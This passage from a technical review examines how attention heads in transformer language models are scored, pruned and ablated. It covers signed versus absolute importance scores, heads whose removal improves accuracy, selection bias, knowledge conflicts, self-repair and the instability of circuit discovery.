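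*Movement Pruning* (2020) gives a reason to keep the sign when scores change continually during training. The method removes individual weights while fine-tuning a model, and a removed weight can replace an active one if its score becomes higher. Each replacement is guaranteed to lower the training loss under certain conditions, including a smooth loss and a small learning rate. The guarantee fails if the method uses the absolute values of the scores. The proof concerns single weights in a model that is still learning, so it gives little support for using signed scores to remove whole heads from a finished model.

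### Absolute scores in later work

Researchers still use Michel and colleagues' score. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combine it with attention entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. Their method favours heads with concentrated attention as well as those with high gradient scores. They interpret the gradient score as part of an upper limit on the damage from pruning:

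**average rise in loss ≤ sum of the removed heads' importance scores + a curvature term.**

The limit holds because a number is never larger than its absolute value. It can be loose. If a head's estimated effects are +2 and −2, the average change is 0 but its importance score is 2. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the score stays "conservative by construction" even where removing a head would lower the loss. A low score therefore indicates that removal is safe as far as the gradient can predict, but removing a head with a high score may not hurt.

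This reasoning doesn't by itself justify taking the absolute value on every input, because the absolute value of the signed mean also gives an upper limit, and a tighter one (0 in the example). Unlike that value, A also gives an upper limit on the average size of the changes on individual inputs, including those that cancel. The curvature term can also matter more than its size relative to A suggests. Near a stationary point the signed gradients average almost zero, so most of the actual rise in loss can come from curvature, even if the curvature term is usually much smaller than the importance scores, as Choi and colleagues argue.

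Experiments by Choi and colleagues nevertheless show that the absolute score is useful for compression. BERT averaged 86.8 points on eight language tasks before pruning. The table gives its average after heads were removed by different rules.

| Share of heads removed | At random | Gradient score | Gradient score and attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
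| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

*Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) gives Michel and colleagues' formula, which takes an absolute value for each example. But the paper's program adds up the contributions from all the examples in a batch before taking the absolute value. Helpful and harmful effects can therefore cancel within a batch, which the absolute value was meant to prevent.

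Near the end of training, this may matter less than it seems. If a head's gate derivatives average zero and have standard deviation σ, the absolute value of their mean over a random batch of B examples averages about 0.80σ/√B. If this holds for every head, a larger batch shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes if some heads have derivatives that are consistently positive or consistently negative, like the steady head in the earlier batch-size example.

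JadAllah and colleagues tested their score on a transformer with 48 heads and 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads, which gave 160 cases. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 cases (72.5%), random removal in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first in 11. The batch-level score is therefore informative, but the researchers did not compare it with a score that takes the absolute value for each example.

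*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) takes the absolute value of a head's effect on each sequence before averaging, then removes the quarter of heads (36) with the lowest rescaled scores. Repeating the scoring under a different training budget selected the same 36 heads in one of three models. In each of the other two, one head changed places with another that had nearly the same score, so the ranking in these models was stable even near the cutoff, where noise would matter most.

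The computation required can determine whether a score keeps the sign. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied the 66-billion-parameter language model OPT-66B. It has only 64 feed-forward networks (the MLPs between attention layers), so they removed each one in turn and kept the sign of the change in accuracy. On two of the 14 tasks, removing a single network could raise or lower accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. The model's 4,608 attention heads were too many to test individually, so they scored the heads with Michel and colleagues' absolute gradient score. Using this score, they could remove about 70% of the heads with little loss in average accuracy, but they could not tell which heads were harmful.

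The gradient method can keep the sign. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) defines a signed gate derivative, which distinguishes supportive heads from potentially harmful ones, and its absolute value, which serves as an importance score. Both come from the same backward pass, so keeping the sign takes no extra model runs.

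## Does removing harmful heads improve a model on new data?

Removing harmful heads can improve a model on new questions of the kind used to find those heads. Held and Yang's multilingual gains were early evidence of this, and Nguyen and colleagues have since found gains in all twelve combinations of model and task that they report. Researchers have rarely checked how the same removals affect other tasks, and one such check found a loss of 17 percentage points.

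### Twelve held-out tests

Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3, which answered without its optional step-by-step reasoning. The tasks were arithmetic, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MBPP (writing short Python programs). For each model and task, they searched for harmful heads on one set of questions, the discovery set:

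1. They zeroed each of the model's 576 or 672 heads on its own and recorded the accuracy.
2. They kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results.
3. They compared all subsets of one, two or three of these heads, which makes 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 subsets.
4. They fixed the best subset and measured its effect on a separate test set.

The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, which is the head effect with its sign reversed.

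| Model | Arithmetic (1,000 questions) | BoolQ (3,270) | HellaSwag (10,042) | MBPP (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +13.10 | +2.35 | +1.29 | +1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.40 | +2.14 | +1.63 | +1.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.30 | +2.54 | +2.14 | +5.20 |

The largest gain, for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, eliminated 44% of the model's errors. Nine of the twelve gains are between 1.29 and 2.54 points.

### Luck in choosing the heads

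A search over many heads will find some that look harmful by chance. Suppose that removing any one of 576 heads changes 5% of the answers on a discovery set of 2,000 questions, and that each change is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong. The net result of 100 such changes has a standard deviation of 10 answers, or 0.5 percentage points. No head is harmful in this example, but removing the one that looks most harmful would appear to raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. If the effects of different heads added up, removing the three that look most harmful would appear to gain about 4 points, but the expected gain on new questions would be zero.

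This is selection bias, and it affects both stages of the search, because the best of 175 subsets is partly the luckiest. The gain on the discovery set is therefore no evidence of a real improvement. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the bias by fixing each subset before they tested it, so only ordinary sampling error remains. If repairs and breakages nearly balance,

**standard error of the gain ≈ √(number of answers that flip) / number of questions.**

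The smallest gain in the table, 1.29 points on HellaSwag, is also one of the more statistically reliable. The model got 130 more answers right out of 10,042. Even if a tenth of all answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 0.32 points, a quarter of the gain. The BoolQ gains are about as reliable.

Three other gains could be due to chance. SmolLM3's gain of 1.60 points on MBPP is 8 more working programs out of 500, which is significant at the 5% level only if removing the heads broke no more than two programs that had worked before. Qwen's gain of 9 programs is significant only if no more than four broke, and its gain of 14 correct arithmetic answers only if about 15 or fewer answers went from right to wrong. The published results give the net gains but not how many programs or answers got worse, so we can't tell whether any of the three gains is significant.

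The twelve results are stronger evidence together than individually. If removing the selected heads made no difference, all twelve changes would be positive about once in 4,000 attempts. The models share test questions, so the results are not fully independent, but the pattern is still unlikely to be luck.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about whether a different discovery sample would yield the same heads or similar gains. Their search can miss heads that are harmful only in combination. They compared each pruned model only with the intact one, not with a model missing random heads, so the results do not show how much of each gain depends on which heads were removed. They also tested each subset of heads only on the task they had used to select it.

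### A conflict between two tasks

Nguyen and colleagues prove that when two tasks disagree about one feature, training can leave a small attention model with heads whose removal improves performance on a task.

Every input includes a number U, which is +1 or −1. In task 1, the right answer depends only on another feature, V. In task 2, the right answer is a × U plus a multiple of a third feature, W. The model multiplies U by the same coefficient, w, in both tasks. The ideal value of w is 0 for task 1 and a for task 2.

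If the model handles V and W perfectly, the squared error is w² in task 1 and (w − a)² in task 2. Training with equal weight on both tasks minimises

**average squared error = ½ × [w² + (w − a)²],**

which is lowest at w = a/2. Both tasks then have an error of a²/4. If one head supplies the whole coefficient and does nothing else, removing it sets w to 0. The error in task 1 falls from a²/4 to 0, and the error in task 2 rises from a²/4 to a². With a = 2, the numbers are:

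| Task | Ideal coefficient | Error of the intact model | Error without the head | Head effect (score = −error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 |

These effects are the same on every input within a task. With equally many inputs from both tasks, the mean help is 1.5, the mean harm is 0.5 and the signed mean is +1. For any a, these means are 3a²/8, a²/8 and a²/4. The signed mean correctly indicates that the head is worth keeping for the two tasks combined, but it does not show the harm to task 1. Similarly, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small hurts performance on IOI and helps on ordinary text.

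A signed average of gradients would not show even the overall benefit, because the attribution scores are −2 for task 1 and +2 for task 2. These scores cancel, as expected at the end of training.

Two theorems explain how a single head could harm task 1 while helping task 2. According to the first, gradient descent from small random starting weights concentrates each feature in one of the three heads. Each head is equally likely to carry a given feature, regardless of where the other features end up. According to the second, if the head that carries U carries neither V nor W, removing it improves task 1 and harms task 2. The probability of this case is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Removing the head would also improve task 1 if it carried W as well as U, because W is always 0 in that task. Removal therefore helps task 1 in at least two thirds of cases. If the head also carried V, removing it would take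 away the signal that task 1 needs.

The proofs assume that the features are given in advance, that the weight matrices cannot mix them, and that training uses exact gradients on unlimited data without noise. The conflict also depends on the model being simple. V is always 0 in task 2 and W is always 0 in task 1, so a more flexible model could tell the tasks apart and use U only where it helps. Nguyen and colleagues present the theory as one possible mechanism and say it does not establish why removing heads helped the language models.

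### Harm that training tolerates

Harmful parts can also remain after training because different computations share limited space. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers per position. They calculated the strength of every direct connection from an input token to an output token. These connections all pass through the same 256 numbers, so training cannot set each one separately.

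The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only do harm. The harm is very small because other parts of the model raise the logits of other tokens much more. The connection's effect on the predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most influential connections from "IN". More generally, the connections with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and harmful ones had much smaller effects. Correcting such small errors during training would bring little benefit and could disturb useful connections that share the same parameters.

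The study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a connection helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness as the signed mean change in loss after removing a connection. A single connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so they used up to a billion tokens to determine the sign of its average effect.

These results concern individual connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters. They make it plausible that large models contain many slightly harmful parts, but they don't readily explain a 13-point gain from removing at most three heads.

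### Heads associated with right and wrong predictions

The code study *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* chose heads by the sign of their SHAP values, which come from a separate classifier that uses the attention patterns of all the heads to predict whether the language model's next token is right. A head's value is positive if its pattern counted as evidence that the token was right, and negative if it counted as evidence that the token was wrong. These values do not measure the head's effect on the language model.

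The researchers zeroed growing numbers of heads from both ends of this scale in StarCoder2 models completing Java code. They tested each change on 1,000 predictions the intact model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads from either end raised the number of right predictions. The largest net gain was 271, for the 15-billion-parameter model predicting the end of a line. For text strings, the largest was 112, for the three-billion-parameter model.

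The gain of 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, is this large only because the model originally got half of the sample wrong. Suppose removing some heads corrects 35% of wrong predictions and makes 8% of right ones wrong. With 1,000 of each, the net gain is 350 − 80 = 270. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates give a gain of 0.2 × 35 − 0.8 × 8 = 0.6 points. If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by 3.7 points. The study therefore shows that removing heads can correct many errors, but not that it would raise accuracy in everyday use by anything close to 13.6 points.

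The sign of a head's SHAP value did not reliably show whether to remove the head. Zeroing heads with high positive values did not immediately lower accuracy, as it should have if the sign were a reliable guide. SHAP values measure association, and a pattern that tends to accompany right answers may not help produce them. The same head can also have a positive value when it shows one pattern and a negative value when it shows another. Heads with extreme values were important to the model's performance, but ablation was needed to find out whether removing them helped.

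In the smallest StarCoder2 model, which has 720 heads, removing 200 heads with high values or 100 with low values made performance on text strings collapse. For line endings, it took 400 high-value heads or 200 low-value ones. After the collapse, every prediction was wrong. Removing random heads, or heads with values near zero, caused a more gradual decline. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads settles the competition, while removing many breaks the last working circuit.

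### Mathematical reasoning

In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed individual heads in four models and tested the models on the 500 math problems in MATH500. Removing one head in the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in several models, but many other removals seemed to help. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing a single head raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%.

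These first results have selection bias because the researchers chose the best head to remove for each subject and layer using the same problems they used to measure the gain. The smallest model has 12 heads in each layer, so removing the best one will usually show a gain even if none of them matters.

The effect of removing a head can also differ by subject. Removing head 7 of layer 21 in the same model raised accuracy in geometry from 49% to 61% but lowered it in precalculus from 66% to 59%. That is about five more geometry problems solved and four fewer precalculus problems. The net gain over all 500 problems was about seven, so at least 15 answers must have changed (11 gained and 4 lost). A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 12% of the time or more, even before accounting for this head having been selected from among others.

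The researchers then developed SPRINT, a method that chooses which head to remove for each question. It learns from 1,500 separate training problems which removals lead to right answers on which kinds of question. On the test problems, it outperformed both ordinary random sampling of answers and a random choice among heads whose removal had worked well in training. This is better evidence because the test problems were not used to choose the heads.

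SPRINT's results are not evidence that the removed heads are harmful in general. SPRINT produces N answers to each question, each with a different head removed, and counts the question as solved if any of them is right. When N is above 1, removing a head can lower average accuracy but still raise this score if it solves questions that the other versions miss. A real user would also need a way to recognise the right answer among the N. At N = 1 the score is ordinary accuracy, and SPRINT had some of its largest advantages at N = 1 to 4. Even at these values of N, it removes different heads for different questions, which suits heads whose effects change sign from one question to the next.

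### Memory against context

A head can also be helpful or harmful depending on which answer the user wants. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital. A model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the context. Some heads favour the answer from memory, and others favour the answer from the context.

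To find heads that oppose the context, the researchers replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt where a placeholder stood for "Rome", and held the other heads fixed. The score is

**score = average of [D with the head intact − D with its output replaced],**

where D is the probability of the context answer minus that of the memory answer. This is a signed mean of head effects, and heads with the most negative scores work hardest against the context. Jin and colleagues removed the most negative few percent, after choosing the percentage on 200 development examples. A similar score for memory identified heads to remove when the answer should come from memory.

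Removing one group of heads raised the average share of memory answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7% on questions about capitals. Removing the other group raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers had scored the heads only on capitals, so their other datasets are a better test of whether the results hold on new data. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memory answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

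The method did not always work on new questions. After Jin and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to favour the context, the share of questions about continents that it answered from the context fell from 80.8% to 44.1%. The share it answered from memory also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half the time it gave neither answer.

A more practical test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, and measured recall, which is whether the response contains the correct answer. Removing 3% of heads improved recall from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The paper's headline figure of 6.2 points matches the results for removing heads and also instructing the model to rely on the passages. In all three models, removing 5% of heads gave smaller gains than removing 3%.

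Jin and colleagues did not measure how pruning affects a model's other abilities. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared their method with others on six kinds of factual question, with and without false text in the prompt. The aim was always to answer from memory. The table shows the average accuracy of a small Gemma model.

| Version of the model | No false text | One false sentence | Persuasive false paragraph |
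|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Pruned by the method of Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Heads with consistent effects, adjusted in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Heads with consistent effects, adjusted using two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Pruning made the model much better at ignoring false text but lowered its accuracy by 17 points when there was no false text. On questions about who wrote a book, accuracy without false text fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. In Llama 2, average accuracy without false text fell by only 1.9 points, and in Llama 3 it rose by 2.0 points.

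Li and colleagues found that the effect of removing a head can reverse when the form of the false text changes. Removing head 9.3 of the Gemma model raised the probability of the context answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained one false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a persuasive paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that changing one head can reliably steer a model towards either memory or context.

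Li and colleagues' method therefore selects a head only if changing it does not work against the wanted answer in any tested condition. This is stricter than requiring a favourable signed mean over all conditions, since a large benefit in one condition cannot make up for harm in another. The method then scales the selected heads' outputs up or down. The full version first runs the model unchanged to record those outputs, then uses the recordings to adjust a second run. Even the single-run version avoided most of the loss on questions without false text. The selection rule probably contributed, but the method also changes far fewer heads than pruning usually does, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect.

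### Changes outside the chosen benchmark

Removing heads can improve a model's benchmark score while changing behaviour that the benchmark does not measure. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested whether their pruned models could still reproduce passages memorised from the training data. They used 5,540 passages for which the intact GPT-2 XL, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. After they removed the 729 heads that had seemed unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia text, the model could do this for only 473 of the passages, a fall of 91%.

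Removing heads from two larger Pythia models also slightly improved their predictions on Wikipedia text and greatly reduced verbatim recall. Results were less consistent when the researchers chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy on separate LAMBADA passages rose from 61.3% to 61.5% in GPT-2 XL and from 74.9% to 75.4% in the smaller Pythia model, but fell from 78.1% to 77.6% in the larger one.

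Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro regard the loss of verbatim recall as a benefit, because memorised passages can expose private or copyrighted material. It would be a drawback for someone who wanted an exact quotation. Either way, the removed heads affected the model's predictions on these passages. Before pruning, the average logit gap between GPT-2 XL's first and second choices of token was 7.68 on memorised text and 2.02 on other text. Pruning reduced the gap to 3.86 on memorised text and 1.76 on other text. An average over ordinary text would give little weight to the memorised passages, where removing these heads made the most difference.

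## Does a head keep the same sign when the input or the other heads change?

A head's sign depends on the input and on the other heads. Head 9.3 of the small Gemma model reversed its effect when the form of the false text changed, and a head can also switch between helping and hurting when other heads are turned on or off. In an experiment on Llama 3 models, at least 19% of each model's heads counted as helpful in some runs and harmful in others on the same grammar tasks. The measured effect also depends on how later heads react to an ablation and on what replaces the ablated head's output.

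### One gate for each head

Most of the experiments so far remove one head from an otherwise intact model. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all the heads together, multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Michel and colleagues only took derivatives with respect to such gates, but this paper trains them by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training aims to make the correct text as probable as possible, so the gates of helpful heads rise towards 1 and those of harmful heads fall towards 0.

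A head that makes no difference to the task gets no push in either direction. If its gate ends near 1, that could mean that the model needs the head or just that nothing turned it down. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues add a weak pressure on every gate g:

**quantity to minimise = loss on the task − λ × sum over heads of ln(g / (1 − g)).**

They clip the second term so that the task loss stays dominant, and fit the gates three times:

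1. The first fit uses λ = 0 and provides a shared starting point.
2. The second starts from there with a positive λ, which pushes gates towards 1. Its result is called G⁺.
3. The third starts from the same point with a negative λ, which pushes gates towards 0. Its result is called G⁻.

A head is probably useful if its gate stays on despite the pressure to remove it, and probably harmful if its gate stays off despite the pressure to keep it. An irrelevant head's gate turns on or off depending on which pressure is applied.

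| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.8 scores 0.8 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.18 for irrelevance. If G⁻ were 0.1 instead, facilitation would fall to 0.1, irrelevance would rise to 0.81, and interference would stay at 0.1.

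The labels are closer to a signed mean than to a mean absolute effect, because each gate has one value for the whole dataset. If a head helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half, the opposing effects on its gate roughly cancel, and the head is likely to be labeled irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues checked the labels by ablation. Starting from the gates in G⁺, they went through the heads in order of each score and compared the log-probability of the correct text when the heads' gates were set to 0 and to 1. As predicted, turning off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, turning off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and turning off interfering heads raised it until none were left. But they kept the other heads at their fitted gate values, so the check does not show that removing an interfering head from the intact model would help.

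### Ten runs with different labels

The researchers repeated the fits with ten random seeds for each of four Llama 3 models (one to eight billion parameters) on three tasks. They labeled a head as facilitating or interfering in a run if the relevant score was at least 0.5. Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads had one of these labels in at least one run, but few had the same label in all ten. The table gives the range over the four models.

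| Task | Facilitating in at least one run | Facilitating in all ten | Interfering in at least one run | Interfering in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 67.9–72.8% | 0.7–1.5% | 51.3–59.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 56.6–75.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 22.2–55.7% | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 74.4–81.1% | 18.3–38.3% | 13.8–47.2% | 0.1–1.3% |

These columns make the contrast look larger than it is, because a head can much more easily get the interfering label in at least one of ten runs than in all ten. If every head had an independent 8% chance of getting that label in each run, 57% of heads would get it at least once and practically none would get it every time. The syntax figures are therefore compatible with fewer than a tenth of heads interfering in a typical run.

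The percentages imply that many heads change sign. In the instruction-tuned three-billion-parameter model, 72.8% of heads were facilitating on syntax at least once and 56.1% were interfering at least once. These add up to 128.9%, so at least 28.9% of heads must have had both labels. The same calculation gives at least 19% in each of the other models.

Roles were steadier on mathematics, where 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 25.6% on syntax. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics is more complex and needs a larger part of the model. That would leave fewer alternative sets of heads that could do the task.

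The number of heads with each role varied little between models. The correlation between two models' score distributions on the same task averaged 99.2% and was never below 94.9%. The share of heads that interfere with a task can therefore be predictable even though different heads interfere from run to run.

### Why the runs disagree

Redundancy is one reason a head's label can change between runs. Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, can supply a signal that the task needs. Under pressure to remove heads, the fit keeps one of them at random, so head A is facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. Ablating either head alone in the intact model would have no effect, but ablating both would severely hurt performance.

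For a head to change sign, other heads must alter what its output does to the score. Suppose the ideal sum of three heads' outputs is 3, and the loss is the squared distance from 3. Heads A and B each contribute +3 and head C contributes −3:

| Active heads besides C | Loss with C | Loss without C | Effect of C (score = −loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 9 | +9 |
| Only A | 9 | 0 | −9 |

Head C has the same output in both rows. It corrects an excess when A and B are both on, but removes the signal when only one of them is. A fit will therefore keep C if it keeps both A and B, and turn C off if it keeps only A.

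Nam and colleagues conclude that heads belong to several overlapping subcircuits and that their roles depend on which other heads are active. A single run might therefore find a circuit that doesn't use a given head, so when they compared their scores with activation patching, they took each head's highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 runs. Heads that patching had identified as important scored much higher than the rest.

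Some of the disagreement between runs could still be noise from the fitting. A head with a weak effect may fall on either side of 0.5 without belonging to a distinct circuit, and the percentages do not show which explanation is right. Held and Yang instead use Shapley values, which average a head's effect over many combinations of other heads, but that average can also hide a change of sign.

### Later heads that compensate

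Ablating one head also changes the outputs of later heads, because they receive different inputs. The resulting self-repair distorts the measured effect. On IOI, the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 contribute to self-repair because they suppress "Mary" only to the extent that earlier heads predict it, so they suppress it less when the name movers are ablated.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributes to the repair. They recorded its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation of the name movers (x) and afterwards (y), and calculated

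**share of the repair = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all later components.**

Suppose a negative head contributes −2.0 before the ablation and −0.8 afterwards. Its contribution still counts against the right answer, but it has risen by 1.2. If the contributions of all later components rise by a total of 3.0, this head accounts for 40% of the rise. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the rise.

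Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way. They pay less attention to a name while the name movers are copying it, but attend to it more and copy it themselves when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads did not depend much on the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary". Something else in that output must control them, so copy suppression cannot fully explain self-repair.

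Both kinds of repair make the name movers look less important than they are. In an average over inputs, a name mover could rank below a weaker head that has no backup.

Repair can also hide the effect of a negative head. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less once 10.7 has lowered its score, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. On web text, McDougall and colleagues cut off the influence of 10.7 on later components but kept its direct contribution to the output. The loss rose about twice as much when they also cut the connection to 11.10 as when they left it intact, so up to half of the indirect effect of 10.7 on the loss runs through 11.10. To their surprise, the KL divergence hardly differed between the two cases.

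An ordinary ablation of 10.7 therefore tends to understate the head's effect, whether that effect is positive or negative. On IOI, removing 10.7 raises the logit difference, but 11.10 then responds more strongly and cancels part of the increase. Ablating both heads together would measure their combined effect without this particular compensation.

### Large effects that nearly cancel

Self-repair is a case of direct and indirect effects with opposite signs, which gradient-based estimates handle badly when the two nearly cancel.

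Kramár and colleagues found likely examples among the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country a city is in. They divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. For three neurons whose effects ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated, the ratios were 12.2, 5.35 and 0.

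At a ratio of 12.2, a small percentage error in the indirect effect can cause a large percentage error in the total. If the total effect is +1 and the direct effect is +12.2, the indirect effect is −11.2. The table shows how the estimated total changes if the direct estimate is exact but the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect.

| Overestimate of the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
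|---|---|---|
| None | −11.2 | +1.0 |
| 9% | −12.2 | 0.0 |
| 18% | −13.2 | −1.0 |

An error of 9% makes the neuron drop out of the ranking, and an error of 18% makes it look as harmful as it is actually helpful. With a ratio of 5.35, an error of about 23% would bring the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect routes.

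GradDrop, their remedy for this problem, recovered all three neurons. But it averages absolute values, so a researcher who needs the sign then has to run exact ablation.

Most of the misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected for attention components had a different cause. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its inputs, so the gradient is almost zero even if a large change would shift the head's attention to another word. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. They also found that whether direct and indirect effects nearly cancel depends on the pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs therefore made GradDrop less necessary.

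### Variation from one input to the next

A component's effect can vary between inputs even if the experimenter changes no other component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They used the IOI task and the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. For each input, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt and recorded the exact change in the output.

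The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the size of the mean. With a gradient-based estimate instead of exact patching, it often exceeded the mean. The researchers conclude that a component's causal effect is a random variable that depends on the input and the corrupted prompt, rather than a fixed property.

Whether this much variation changes the sign is another matter. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean determines how often they point the other way:

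| Standard deviation ÷ size of the mean | Inputs with the opposite sign | Consistency, \|M\|/A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.56 |

By this calculation, a typical exact effect in the study varies a lot in size but rarely changes sign. The estimates look less consistent largely because of estimation error. Some components vary far more. The ratio is about 26 for head 24.5 of Pythia-6.9B, which favours the false answer on some questions and the true one on others. A head's effect combines the effects of many connections, so it could be more or less consistent than they are.

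Méloux and colleagues then examined how such variation affects the circuits that a search selects. They ran a gradient-based search repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The first row of the table comes from 100 random resamples of the same dataset, drawn with replacement. The last column is for two circuits of 100 connections each.

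| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.561 | 72 |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamples. A low index can exaggerate the instability, because a search either includes or excludes each connection. A tiny change in score can push a marginal connection over the cutoff, and this counts as much in the index as losing the most important connection. They acknowledge that a circuit may have a stable core even when its peripheral connections change.

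### Is the variation real, and does it matter?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, respond to these findings by treating three kinds of variation separately. They trace part of the variation from resampling to the scoring method. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in K small steps and calculates

**score = total change in the activation × average gradient over the steps.**

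This gives every step equal weight, although the activation may change a lot in one step and very little in the next. Their alternative, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that occurs in that step:

**score = sum over the steps of (gradient × change in the activation during the step).**

Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, and the gradients are +1 and −2. The first formula gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The second gives 9 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = +7. The scores have opposite signs, so they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the component favours the answer. The second better reflects the path because it multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient.

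Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on three tasks, using four GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and measured how much the four resulting circuits overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, so some of the instability is avoidable.

Variation from rephrasing was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that used different sentence templates for the same task. When GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. GPT-2 small also used different circuits for different templates in the other tasks, as did Pythia-160M.

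Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several templates, and they did not paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups.

Rephrasing can reverse the direction of an effect. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one sentence and patched it into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular verb instead. This is a single example with a whole circuit, so we can't infer from it how often individual heads reverse.

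Nam and colleagues provide evidence that a head's effect can depend on the form of the prompt. They prompted a model to turn singular nouns into plurals, using either ten examples or an instruction. They fitted one set of gates on five other word tasks to preserve performance with examples and destroy performance with instructions. On the held-out plural task, these gates cut accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates fitted for the opposite purpose cut accuracy to 0% with examples and 21% with instructions.

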